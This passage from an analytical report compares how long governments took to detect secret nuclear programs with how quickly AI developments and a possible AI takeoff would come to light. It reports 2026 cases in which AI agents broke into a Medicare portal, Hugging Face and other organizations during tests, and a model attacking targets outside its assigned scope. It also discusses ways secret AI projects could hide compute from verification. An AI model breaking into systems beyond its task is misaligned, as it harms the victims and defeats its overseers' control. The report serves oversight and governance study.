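For one attempt, m is 95 percent, for three it is 63 percent, and for ten it is 26 percent. A system with a perfect record over one known attempt could therefore still be very poor.

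The protocol may explain the lack of attempts, since a government that expects to be caught may never start. But governments that intend to cheat may also avoid signing. Baker's other examples have the same weakness. He found one allegation of serious secret cheating under the three US–Russian missile treaties with extensive inspections. Twenty-six years after one of those treaties took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a missile that the treaty banned. Baker tentatively judges the American monitoring adequate, though he calls the timing ambiguous.

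Bollfrass's findings support inspections more directly. Estimates tended to be better where the IAEA applied stricter rules, and he argues that even inspectors who check only open sites make secret work harder to hide. Analysts also learned from which commitments a government refused. Countries with nothing to hide may be both more willing to accept strict inspections and easier to assess correctly, so the inspections may explain only part of the difference.

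### Two American assessments

In 2005 the National Research Council asked how much a state could hide even if it opened its records to inspectors. It estimated that accounting for a country's plutonium would leave an uncertainty of at least 2 percent, and 4 percent for highly enriched uranium. A cheat could not safely hide that whole amount. Suppose a country has 100 tonnes and inspectors can estimate its stock to within 2 tonnes either way, with 95 percent confidence. The chance that a hidden amount h escapes notice is

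Φ(1.96 − h/s)

where s is the standard error, here about 1 tonne, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. Hiding 0.4 tonnes succeeds 94 percent of the time, and hiding 2 tonnes about half the time. On this basis, the council judged that Russia and the United States could each confidently hide material for several hundred weapons. Britain, France and China could hide enough for one or two dozen, and Pakistan, Israel and India enough for one or two at most.

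The council was much more confident about new production. It reviewed American intelligence on ten countries and concluded that "a clandestine nuclear weapons program very likely would not escape early detection". In every known case, it wrote, the United States had learned of the effort well before the country had a device. This is a looser test than this report's definition of recognition. The council counted Iraq as a success because Iraq had not made a weapon, although American analysts had missed its electromagnetic program. The council also assumed that states would declare their nuclear facilities and let inspectors visit suspicious ones.

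Nine years later, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US secretary of defense, reached a much bleaker conclusion. Its *Assessment of Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Technologies* (2014) said that solutions were "inadequate" or, more often, did not exist for small programs, undeclared facilities, unfamiliar technology and countries that would not let inspectors in. The board found many agencies working on parts of the problem, but no group that could clearly describe the whole of it.

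Two surprises had come between the assessments, Syria's reactor and North Korea's centrifuge hall. "We found these at the last moment, if we found them at all," Bruce Riedel, a former CIA official, told the New York Times, in an article the Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations*. According to the article, American officials first learned of the Syrian reactor from Israel. This fits the officials' own account if Israel supplied the photographs that settled the question.

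Much of the disagreement comes from the different cases each group had in mind. The council imagined a country that had agreed to inspections and was building on a substantial scale, while the board imagined one that had agreed to little and wanted only a few weapons. The board also had new work to recommend, and it finished most of its fact-finding in October 2011. It wanted agencies to detect a weapons program as early in its planning as possible, when governments have the most options. It recommended methods used in counterterrorism and conventional war, such as automated tracking and analysis of very large data sets, along with more use of public sources.

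Official follow-up was slow, and commercial satellites improved faster. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), Congress repeatedly asked the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs much of the research, for a detailed monitoring plan, partly because of the board's findings. Congress then commissioned the Academies to study the problem. A federal plan for 2020 to 2024 set research priorities for detection and verification, but the Academies committee had not yet judged in its interim report whether the balance was right.

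Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in 2021, so the IAEA lost its right to visit undeclared sites there at short notice.

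## How quickly AI developments have come to light

The IAEA can send inspectors into nuclear plants, but no comparable body can enter AI laboratories, so governments have mostly learned of AI developments from the companies involved. The clearest dates come from 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) broke into several organizations' computers. Those dates show how long companies took to notice and report what their systems had done. Leaps in capability are harder to date, and for secret AI projects there are only estimates.

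### The Medicare break-in

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health agency. It then found a way into an old statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and copied unpublished figures and internal files. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the data were totals and included no personal information.

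The dates come mainly from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges into a timeline. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message the following afternoon. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, told the country's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about the break-in on 19 September, and he announced it on 24 September.

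Under the coding rules, OpenAI's email was only a tip, so Australian recognition came on 15 September, 88 days after the event. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the break-in and another 29 to report it. The government took five days to read the email and check the claim, and its first response came the same day. But it had also failed to notice the break-in on its own system for 83 days. Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

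Higher-level contact did not get the news to the government sooner. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice. Government officials at first rated the incident's impact "low". On 18 September a ministerial aide was already asking whether OpenAI might announce the incident first.

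### Other break-ins and reporting duties

Three other cases from 2026 have at least approximate dates. On 11–13 July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during faulty tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported that month. Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. Anthropic's earliest breach seems to be older, although the site describes the Gemini case as the first known of its kind.

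| Incident | When it happened | First disclosure outside the developer | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June 2026 | 10 September, to the government | 83 days |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July, by the victim | 3 to 5 days |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April 2026 | 30 July, to the public | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Three companies (Google) | May 2026 | By late September, to the public | At most about 5 months |

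The Hugging Face attack had by far the shortest lag and was the only case in which the victim raised the alarm. It was also much easier to notice. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part, whereas a single agent copied the Medicare files.

Looking for such behavior also shortens the lag. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in unexpected ways. As a result, he said, OpenAI told the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. The lag fell from 83 days to two if the 48 hours ran from the access itself, or from 29 days to two if they ran from OpenAI's discovery of it.

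Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies in Australia still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. According to HeadTopics, the OpenAI agent broke no current Australian law. By early November the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including mandatory reporting within a fixed time. It had not said what the time limit would be, and the legislation is not due to pass until 2027.

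Some reporting duties already apply elsewhere. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. That term mainly covers death, injury and heightened risk of catastrophe, so the Medicare break-in probably would not have counted. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened OpenAI's 29 days of silence, but not the 54 days before it.

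### What governments knew about new models

A developer's own staff are usually the first to see a new capability. AlphaGo's defeat of a Go champion in 2016 and ChatGPT's release in 2022 surprised the public, but the internal results came earlier.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety rules, Reuters reported. On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra had reached that level, and on 3 September it began giving selected organizations access. Governments following the news could therefore have learned of the possibility 27 days before that access began, and of OpenAI's conclusion two days before.

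The British government's AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, in a simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model. The institute reported this on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. The government probably recognized at least some of Astra's abilities before the release, which would make the lag negative when measured from that date. We don't know how long the government took to recognize them after OpenAI's staff first saw them.

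METR, which is not a government body, ran the best-documented outside test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It tested an early version in March 2026 and added the result to its public chart on 8 May, five to ten weeks later. METR estimated that the longest tasks the model had a 50 percent chance of completing would take a skilled person at least 16 hours, but its test tasks were too short to give a more exact figure.

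In both cases outsiders could test the model because the developer gave them access. A company that kept a model for its own use would have less reason to allow this, and there would be no release date to prompt questions.

### Chips, power and buildings

A secret AI project would leave some footprint, because training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips. Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Each H100 draws roughly a kilowatt, including its share of the server's power.

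*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data center would have to be for outsiders to miss it. Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and were assessing proposed treaties to limit AI development. Satellites can spot a large data center mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat but fits in about 2,000 square meters, so it needs cooling towers or large water chillers that look out of place beside such a small building. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

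| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What an outsider would see | Detectable by satellite if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plant | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water chillers | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Much less often |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioners | No |

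That site would give off about 5,000 watts per square meter, around 30 times as much as a typical centrifuge plant and half as much as a gaseous diffusion plant. By this measure, a large AI data center is closer to the enrichment plants of the 1940s than to the ones Pakistan and Iran hid.

The 10-megawatt limit rests on thin evidence. It comes mostly from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. It could still be able to find up to about half of small sites, because a program that finds half of them would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

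Electricity records might help find data centers, which draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings do not. But bitcoin mines and refrigerated warehouses also have steady loads, and a 100-kilowatt load would not stand out among millions of ordinary customers. The method also needs the utility's cooperation, which a government running a secret project could block.

Chips are also becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and note that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. The same computing power would need less than 10 megawatts after

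t = ln(130/10) / ln(1.6) ≈ 5.5 years

Counting from the H100's introduction in 2022, that would be around 2028. But a project trying to keep up with the leading companies would probably add more chips, so its footprint might not shrink.

All these estimates assume that nobody hides the site. If someone did, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site of 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible under demanding conditions. Heat sensors would probably find it only in very shallow or calm water, though small underwater microphones might do better. An underground site would be easier to maintain than an underwater one, and its construction would probably be easier to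 hide, but it might be easier to detect once finished. Scher and Thiergart add that reactors like those on aircraft carriers could power such a site without the public grid.

Outsiders could also trace the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI has located about 15 percent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips and identified the owners of 15.7 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that most of the other 4.5 million could be traced too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

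Finding a data center does not reveal its purpose. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's admission that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave Epoch "in the dark about who uses it". Finding a biological laboratory does not reveal its purpose either.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so smuggling gives some indication of how many chips can move unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

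Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. One began with criminal charges and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. The logic is

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China / share of smuggling that anyone detected

The other estimate multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold. The first method gave a median of 530,000 chips and the second 700,000. A simulation combined the two estimates by drawing the uncertain inputs at random thousands of times.

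The smuggling estimate depends heavily on the share detected, which nobody knows. Epoch AI used a median of about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, but a note gives 10 to 60 percent. For the same allegations, a detection rate of 10 percent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 percent.

Investigators are more likely to detect a smuggler eventually than to stop a shipment, because one arrest can reveal years of earlier deals, as it did with the Khan network. Stock checks can also reveal missing processors. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may not have gone to China. The IAEA checks a country's nuclear material in a similar way. Shipping records reveal much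 less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, but prosecutors in one case allege that $2.5 billion of servers were diverted.

The public also learns later than officials do. According to Epoch AI, the US Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the front company in that case long before prosecutors made the allegations public.

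This evidence shows that large numbers of chips can change hands before outsiders know where they are. It does not show that China has a secret AI project. Reselling the chips is legal there, and many buyers ordered a few hundred at a time.

### How large a secret project could be

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled a secret project for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centers. It estimated that in the year before the deal, China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

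Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post on the scenario, makes the inspections sound stricter. It says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were in audited sites. The model's upper end of 1.4 percent is a share of the world's AI computing power. On Epoch AI's numbers, China had about 9 percent of that power at the end of 2025, so 1.4 percent of the world's total would be about 15 percent of China's. The shares may be different by the time of the scenario's deal, but the blog's figure looks optimistic compared with the model's upper end.

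In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has 200 million by then and uses about half of them for AI research, so the secret project would have about 0.5 percent as much computing power as all other AI research. The group argues that this would make the project very slow. Its members disagreed about the modeling and consider this one of the areas most in need of further work.

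### Research that needs few chips

Critics of that argument expect someone to find a much more efficient way to train AI, which would make a small secret project dangerous. Outsiders might find such a discovery almost impossible to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

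The counterargument is that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher cites evidence that the value of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A secret project would therefore need a larger and more visible cluster to find out which ideas work. How much a shortage of computing power slows AI research is still disputed.

People may be easier to watch than chips. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people, at most, have the skills to advance leading AI systems, so agencies could monitor many of them and offer rewards to informants. He suggests copying the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

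That advantage would shrink if AI systems did most of the research. In the earlier formula, with the same one-in-a-thousand chance per person of exposing the project each year, cutting a project from 300 people to 30 raises its chance of staying secret for ten years from about 5 percent to 74 percent.

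## Detection lags compared with AI takeoff

If AI systems did most of a project's research, fewer people could reveal it, and it might move much faster than any weapons program. A government's chance of noticing in time depends on how long the takeoff lasts, and forecasts of its length range from a few months to several decades.

### How long a takeoff might last

The fast forecasts rely on a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software for building AI, and the better systems then improve it faster still. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if this loop is strong enough, a shortage of chips would not slow it, and dangerous capabilities could appear before safeguards were ready. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, gives one reason to expect speed. He thinks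 fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind today's biggest innovations, while a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI with the same skill.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimate how long takeoff would last in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. In their forecast, takeoff starts with a superhuman coder, an AI that matches the best human programmer in AI research but is faster and cheap enough to run in many copies. It ends with artificial superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. For each step in between, they estimated how long human researchers would need without extra computing power for training, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

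For example, they thought humans would need 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best human researcher to one that is vastly better. They expected AI to make progress 25 times faster at the start of this step and 250 times faster at the end. Those 19 years of work would take about nine months at the starting speed and about four weeks at the final speed. Their median dates for the two milestones are four months apart.

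The forecast's median for the whole takeoff was about a year, with an 80 percent interval of three months to more than 70 years. In the scenario, takeoff lasts nine months. This report counts takeoff from a later point, roughly human-level research ability, and by the forecast's median dates it also lasts nine months from there.

The same group, now called the AI Futures Project, replaced this forecast in December 2025 with the *AI Futures Model*. The model measures takeoff from the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's whole coding staff. With Lifland's settings, it gives a 26 percent chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of that point and a 43 percent chance within three. His own estimates are higher, at 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, manufacturing and the wider economy.

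The new model predicts a slower takeoff mainly because of research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. After examining how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various measures, the group concluded that AI's research taste would improve more slowly than the group had assumed. In the median case, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the one before. In 38 percent of the simulations, successive doublings would get shorter.

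*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) made Kokotajlo's predicted takeoff slightly faster. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower by adding the time a company needs to train a model with its improved methods. Halstead also adjusted his own simulations by hand, giving a quarter of his takeoffs a minimum length of six months to allow for delays that the model misses. He then capped each takeoff at two, five or ten years or left it uncapped, with equal probability, so at least half of them end within five years. His takeoffs stop at an AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which comes before superintelligence. All three forecasters assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so any government slowdown would add to their estimates.

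Skeptics mostly doubt that the feedback loop is strong enough to keep itself going. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of software on AI capability > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. They set the first factor at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI software have both roughly tripled each year, and the third at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many AI tests. The second factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

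Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 percent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers have reported working about four times as fast with a recent Claude model. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, that is a gain of 9 percent per point. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made the engineers more than nine times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

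An average over 16 points can hide such a rise. According to Lifland and colleagues, the speed-up reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. They estimate that the ECI is now growing by 15 points a year, or about nine points in seven months, so the speed-up rose by 14 percent per point. They also note that the newest model was ahead of the long-term trend. Their correction for this in effect stretches the seven months to about twelve and lowers the figure to about 8 percent. AI progress may therefore be well short of the threshold or very close to it, and both estimates depend on employees' reports of their own productivity.

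In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. His reasons, summarized in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, include diminishing returns to research and OpenAI data showing that AI can automate only short pieces of research. He says he could be wrong.

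Other skeptics expect takeoff to last decades. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes their argument that scarce computing power would slow AI research, and that factory construction and regulation would slow its economic effects. The *AI 2027* side replies that better researchers use computing power more efficiently, and that better algorithms account for about half of AI's growth since 2020. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* adds that if the feedback is barely strong enough to produce explosive growth, that growth might take many decades to show up in economic output.

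Forecasters also disagree about whether a takeoff will start soon. In an August 2025 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

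### How much AI changes during a lag

Time matters more in a takeoff than in a weapons program because the thing to be recognized keeps changing. The usual yardstick is METR's task length, counted in hours of skilled human work. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion* reports a long-run doubling time of seven months and a latest doubling of four. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If the doubling time d stays constant, then during a lag L the task length grows by a factor of

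2^(L/d)

| Lag | Historical example | Growth if d is 4 months | Growth if d is 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 days | First Soviet nuclear test to Truman's announcement | 1.15-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 5 months | Decision to send missiles to Cuba to their discovery | 2.4-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 2 years | Fastest recognition of a whole enrichment program | 64-fold | About 300-fold |

The last row is beyond what anyone has measured. If task length grew 64-fold from METR's lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, AI would be completing tasks that take a person about 1,000 hours, or half a working year. Growth of 300-fold would bring that to more than two working years. For large sites, the median time from program start to recognition was at least three years and two months. If task length doubled every 89 days over that period, it would reach about 65 working years, too long for METR to time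 a person doing the same task for comparison.

AI Futures Project suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a trend may continue for about as long as it has lasted. The faster trend dates from 2024, so a two-year extrapolation is near the limit under this rule. The extrapolation also depends on the measure, since a 64-fold increase in task length does not make an AI 64 times as capable or dangerous. On the ECI, two years at the current rate would add about 30 points, nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

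The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, which a takeoff would change. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes b times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

4 × (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b) months

In the table, b = 1.2 matches the AI Futures Project's median for research taste alone, b = 1 is a steady trend, and b = 0.7 is roughly what the *AI 2027* forecast assumed. The group applied these ratios to research speed, so applying them to capability with a four-month start is only an illustration.

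| Time since the start | Each doubling 20 percent longer | Steady doublings | Each doubling 30 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.3-fold | 2.4-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 12 months | 6-fold | 8-fold | 88-fold |
| 24 months | 20-fold | 64-fold | No finite answer |

After five months, the three paths are so close that normal variation between models would hide the difference. After a year, the runaway takeoff is far ahead of the other two. An analyst who waits for the curve to bend clearly upward would therefore recognize a fast takeoff only when most of it was over.

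The calculation has no answer at 24 months because, if the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 30 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4/0.3, or about 13 months. A physical limit has to stop the process before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. It also finds that how long each pass through the feedback loop takes matters a great deal. The August update similarly found a slower takeoff when it added training time.

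### Time left to act

If a government recognizes a takeoff partway through, the time it has left after its first response is

time left = takeoff length − recognition lag − response lag

For example, a government that took five months to recognize a one-year takeoff and four months to respond would have three months left. The next table applies the historical lags to takeoffs of four lengths. The median rows add the median response lag to the median start-to-recognition lag or, for tests, to the hours governments took to recognize them. These sums are approximate because few cases have both lags. The rows for the first Soviet test and the Medicare break-in count from the event itself. "None" means the takeoff would have ended before the response.

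| Historical case or group | Recognition plus response | 3-month takeoff | 1-year takeoff | 3-year takeoff | 10-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and launches, median | 8 to 12 days | 11 to 12 weeks | Over 11 months | Nearly 3 years | Nearly 10 years |
| First Soviet nuclear test | 51 days | About 6 weeks | 10 months | 2 years 10 months | Nearly 10 years |
| Medicare break-in of 2026 | 88 days | 3 days | 9 months | 2 years 9 months | 9 years 9 months |
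| Missiles in Cuba | About 5 months | None | 7 months | 2 years 7 months | 9 years 7 months |
| Enrichment programs, median | 2½ to 7¼ years | None | None | At most 6 months | 2¾ to 7½ years |
| Large sites, median | 3¼ to 4⅔ years | None | None | None | 5⅓ to 6¾ years |
| Biological programs, median | 16 to 17 years | None | None | None | None |
| Small secrets, median | 12 to 17 years, without a response | None | None | None | None |

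In a three-month takeoff, only the lags for tests and the Medicare break-in leave any time to respond, and the Medicare lag leaves just three days. A one-year takeoff also leaves time if the lag is as short as in the Cuban missile crisis. With the median lag for large sites, even three years is not enough. A government that slow would have at least a 60 percent chance of responding after the takeoff was over by Lifland's own odds, and at least a 43 percent chance by his model's.

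The time left after detection may be too short for some responses. The seven months in the Cuban row would be enough for an order like Kennedy's quarantine, but not to set up a new agency like NASA. A response could also lengthen the takeoff, for example by halting training, so the subtraction most underestimates the time available to governments that can act on AI developers directly.

### Why governments might notice sooner than the table suggests

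The historical lags come mostly from governments watching secret programs in hostile or uncooperative countries. By contrast, many of the leading AI developers are American companies that sell their products and publish results. The US government can question their staff, buy their models and, if Congress agrees, require reports. Anthropic has published a chart of how much of its AI research its models carry out at different levels of autonomy. According to Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, the amount at the highest level was still zero.

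The data centers are also easy to notice. An average one takes about two years to build, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026*. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report by *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

If a takeoff needed more and more computing power, it would have to wait for construction that everyone could see. Cunningham and colleagues think this is possible, because recent algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. A very efficient new method might therefore be of little use until a company had the chips to exploit it.

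*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that AI can become good at most tasks only by practicing them in the real world, which is slow and expensive. If so, automated research alone would not produce general superintelligence quickly. Companies would first have to use AI across the economy, where customers, competitors and regulators would see it.

### Why they might notice later

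A software takeoff could start in data centers that companies already have, without waiting for new buildings. The Manhattan Project shows how much of a program's footprint can come from production. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don’t Seem to Understand Intelligence* cites a calculation by the historian Alex Wellerstein that Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, accounted for 4 percent of the project's cost. The plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. AI's expensive plants are its data centers, which are already built and legal, and a takeoff would begin with a change in what their chips are doing.

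Outsiders would struggle to see that change. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. They also quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing devoted to its own coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it doubled about every 27 days. Satellite images would show the same buildings giving off much the same heat throughout. The public learned of the change because OpenAI chose to announce it.

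An AI takeoff would start without a visible event such as an explosion or launch. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues define an automated coder as an AI that the leading company would keep over its human programmers if it had to choose. This milestone depends on one company's preference, and its managers might never face that choice, so they could pass it without noticing.

The start of a takeoff might not show up in economic data either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow abilities could accelerate first because they rely on tasks such as coding, where a computer can quickly check the answer. A government watching productivity or employment would then see nothing unusual, and revenue might not rise until the company released the new models. Cunningham and colleagues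 also describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up the easy parts of research and then stalls on the rest. A government that treated every spurt as a takeoff would raise false alarms, and its officials might start to ignore the warnings.

Narayanan argues that productivity gains are obvious as they happen, but that true progress becomes clear only in retrospect. Anthropic's progress accelerated in late 2025. In November 2026, Noahpinion quoted a recent report in which METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Even with access to non-public data, METR published this explanation roughly a year after the acceleration. If the acceleration had been the start of a one-year takeoff, the explanation would have come near the takeoff's end.

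Observers had noticed the speedup in AI progress much sooner than that, but they disagreed about its cause. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought the faster METR trend since 2024 probably came from companies spending more on reinforcement learning, a training method based on trial and error. He expected this spending to reach its limits and progress to slow. He considered it plausible, though unlikely, that the trend was the start of a takeoff.

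He also worried that METR would mostly stop measuring task lengths by 2027, because longer tasks cost exponentially more to build and time. Nobody would then be able to tell whether the trend was steady or rising sharply. The August update relies more on surveys of how much AI speeds up programmers, which are cheaper but depend on the judgment of people who work for the companies.

### Which historical clock fits

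Detection lags are shortest when measured from a visible success, such as a test, to its recognition, but this measure fits an AI takeoff worst. It would apply if a company announced a dramatic result, such as an AI that had built its own successor. Such an announcement would come late in the process, just as the Soviet nuclear test of 1949 came after years of work.

The detection lag, measured from a program's start, has in a sense already ended, because leading companies say openly that they want to automate AI research, and governments know it. Officials are in a position like Eisenhower's before Sputnik, when he knew that a satellite was coming but had only a rough idea of when. They could still miss the moment when an AI program they already know about becomes self-sustaining.

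The closest precedents are sites that analysts had found but did not yet understand. After identifying the Yongbyon reactor, the United States took seven years and eight months to state as fact that North Korea had a weapons program. It needed about three years to be sure what Fordow was for, and up to two years to recognize the building at Al Kibar as a reactor. All three lags are longer than a one-year takeoff, and only the Al Kibar lag would leave any time before the end of a three-year takeoff.

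Those lags are a better guide to how a government would judge another country's AI project than to how it would judge a company under its own laws. It could ask the company directly, but the company might not know the answer. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare break-in by its own agent, and a gradual change in the pace of research would be harder to spot than a break-in.

The Soviet Union took 6 to 13 months to discover the British and American bomb project, even with the help of spies, and this is one of the fastest precedents for detection by a foreign rival. With the same lag, a rival would recognize a one-year AI takeoff between its midpoint and just after its end.
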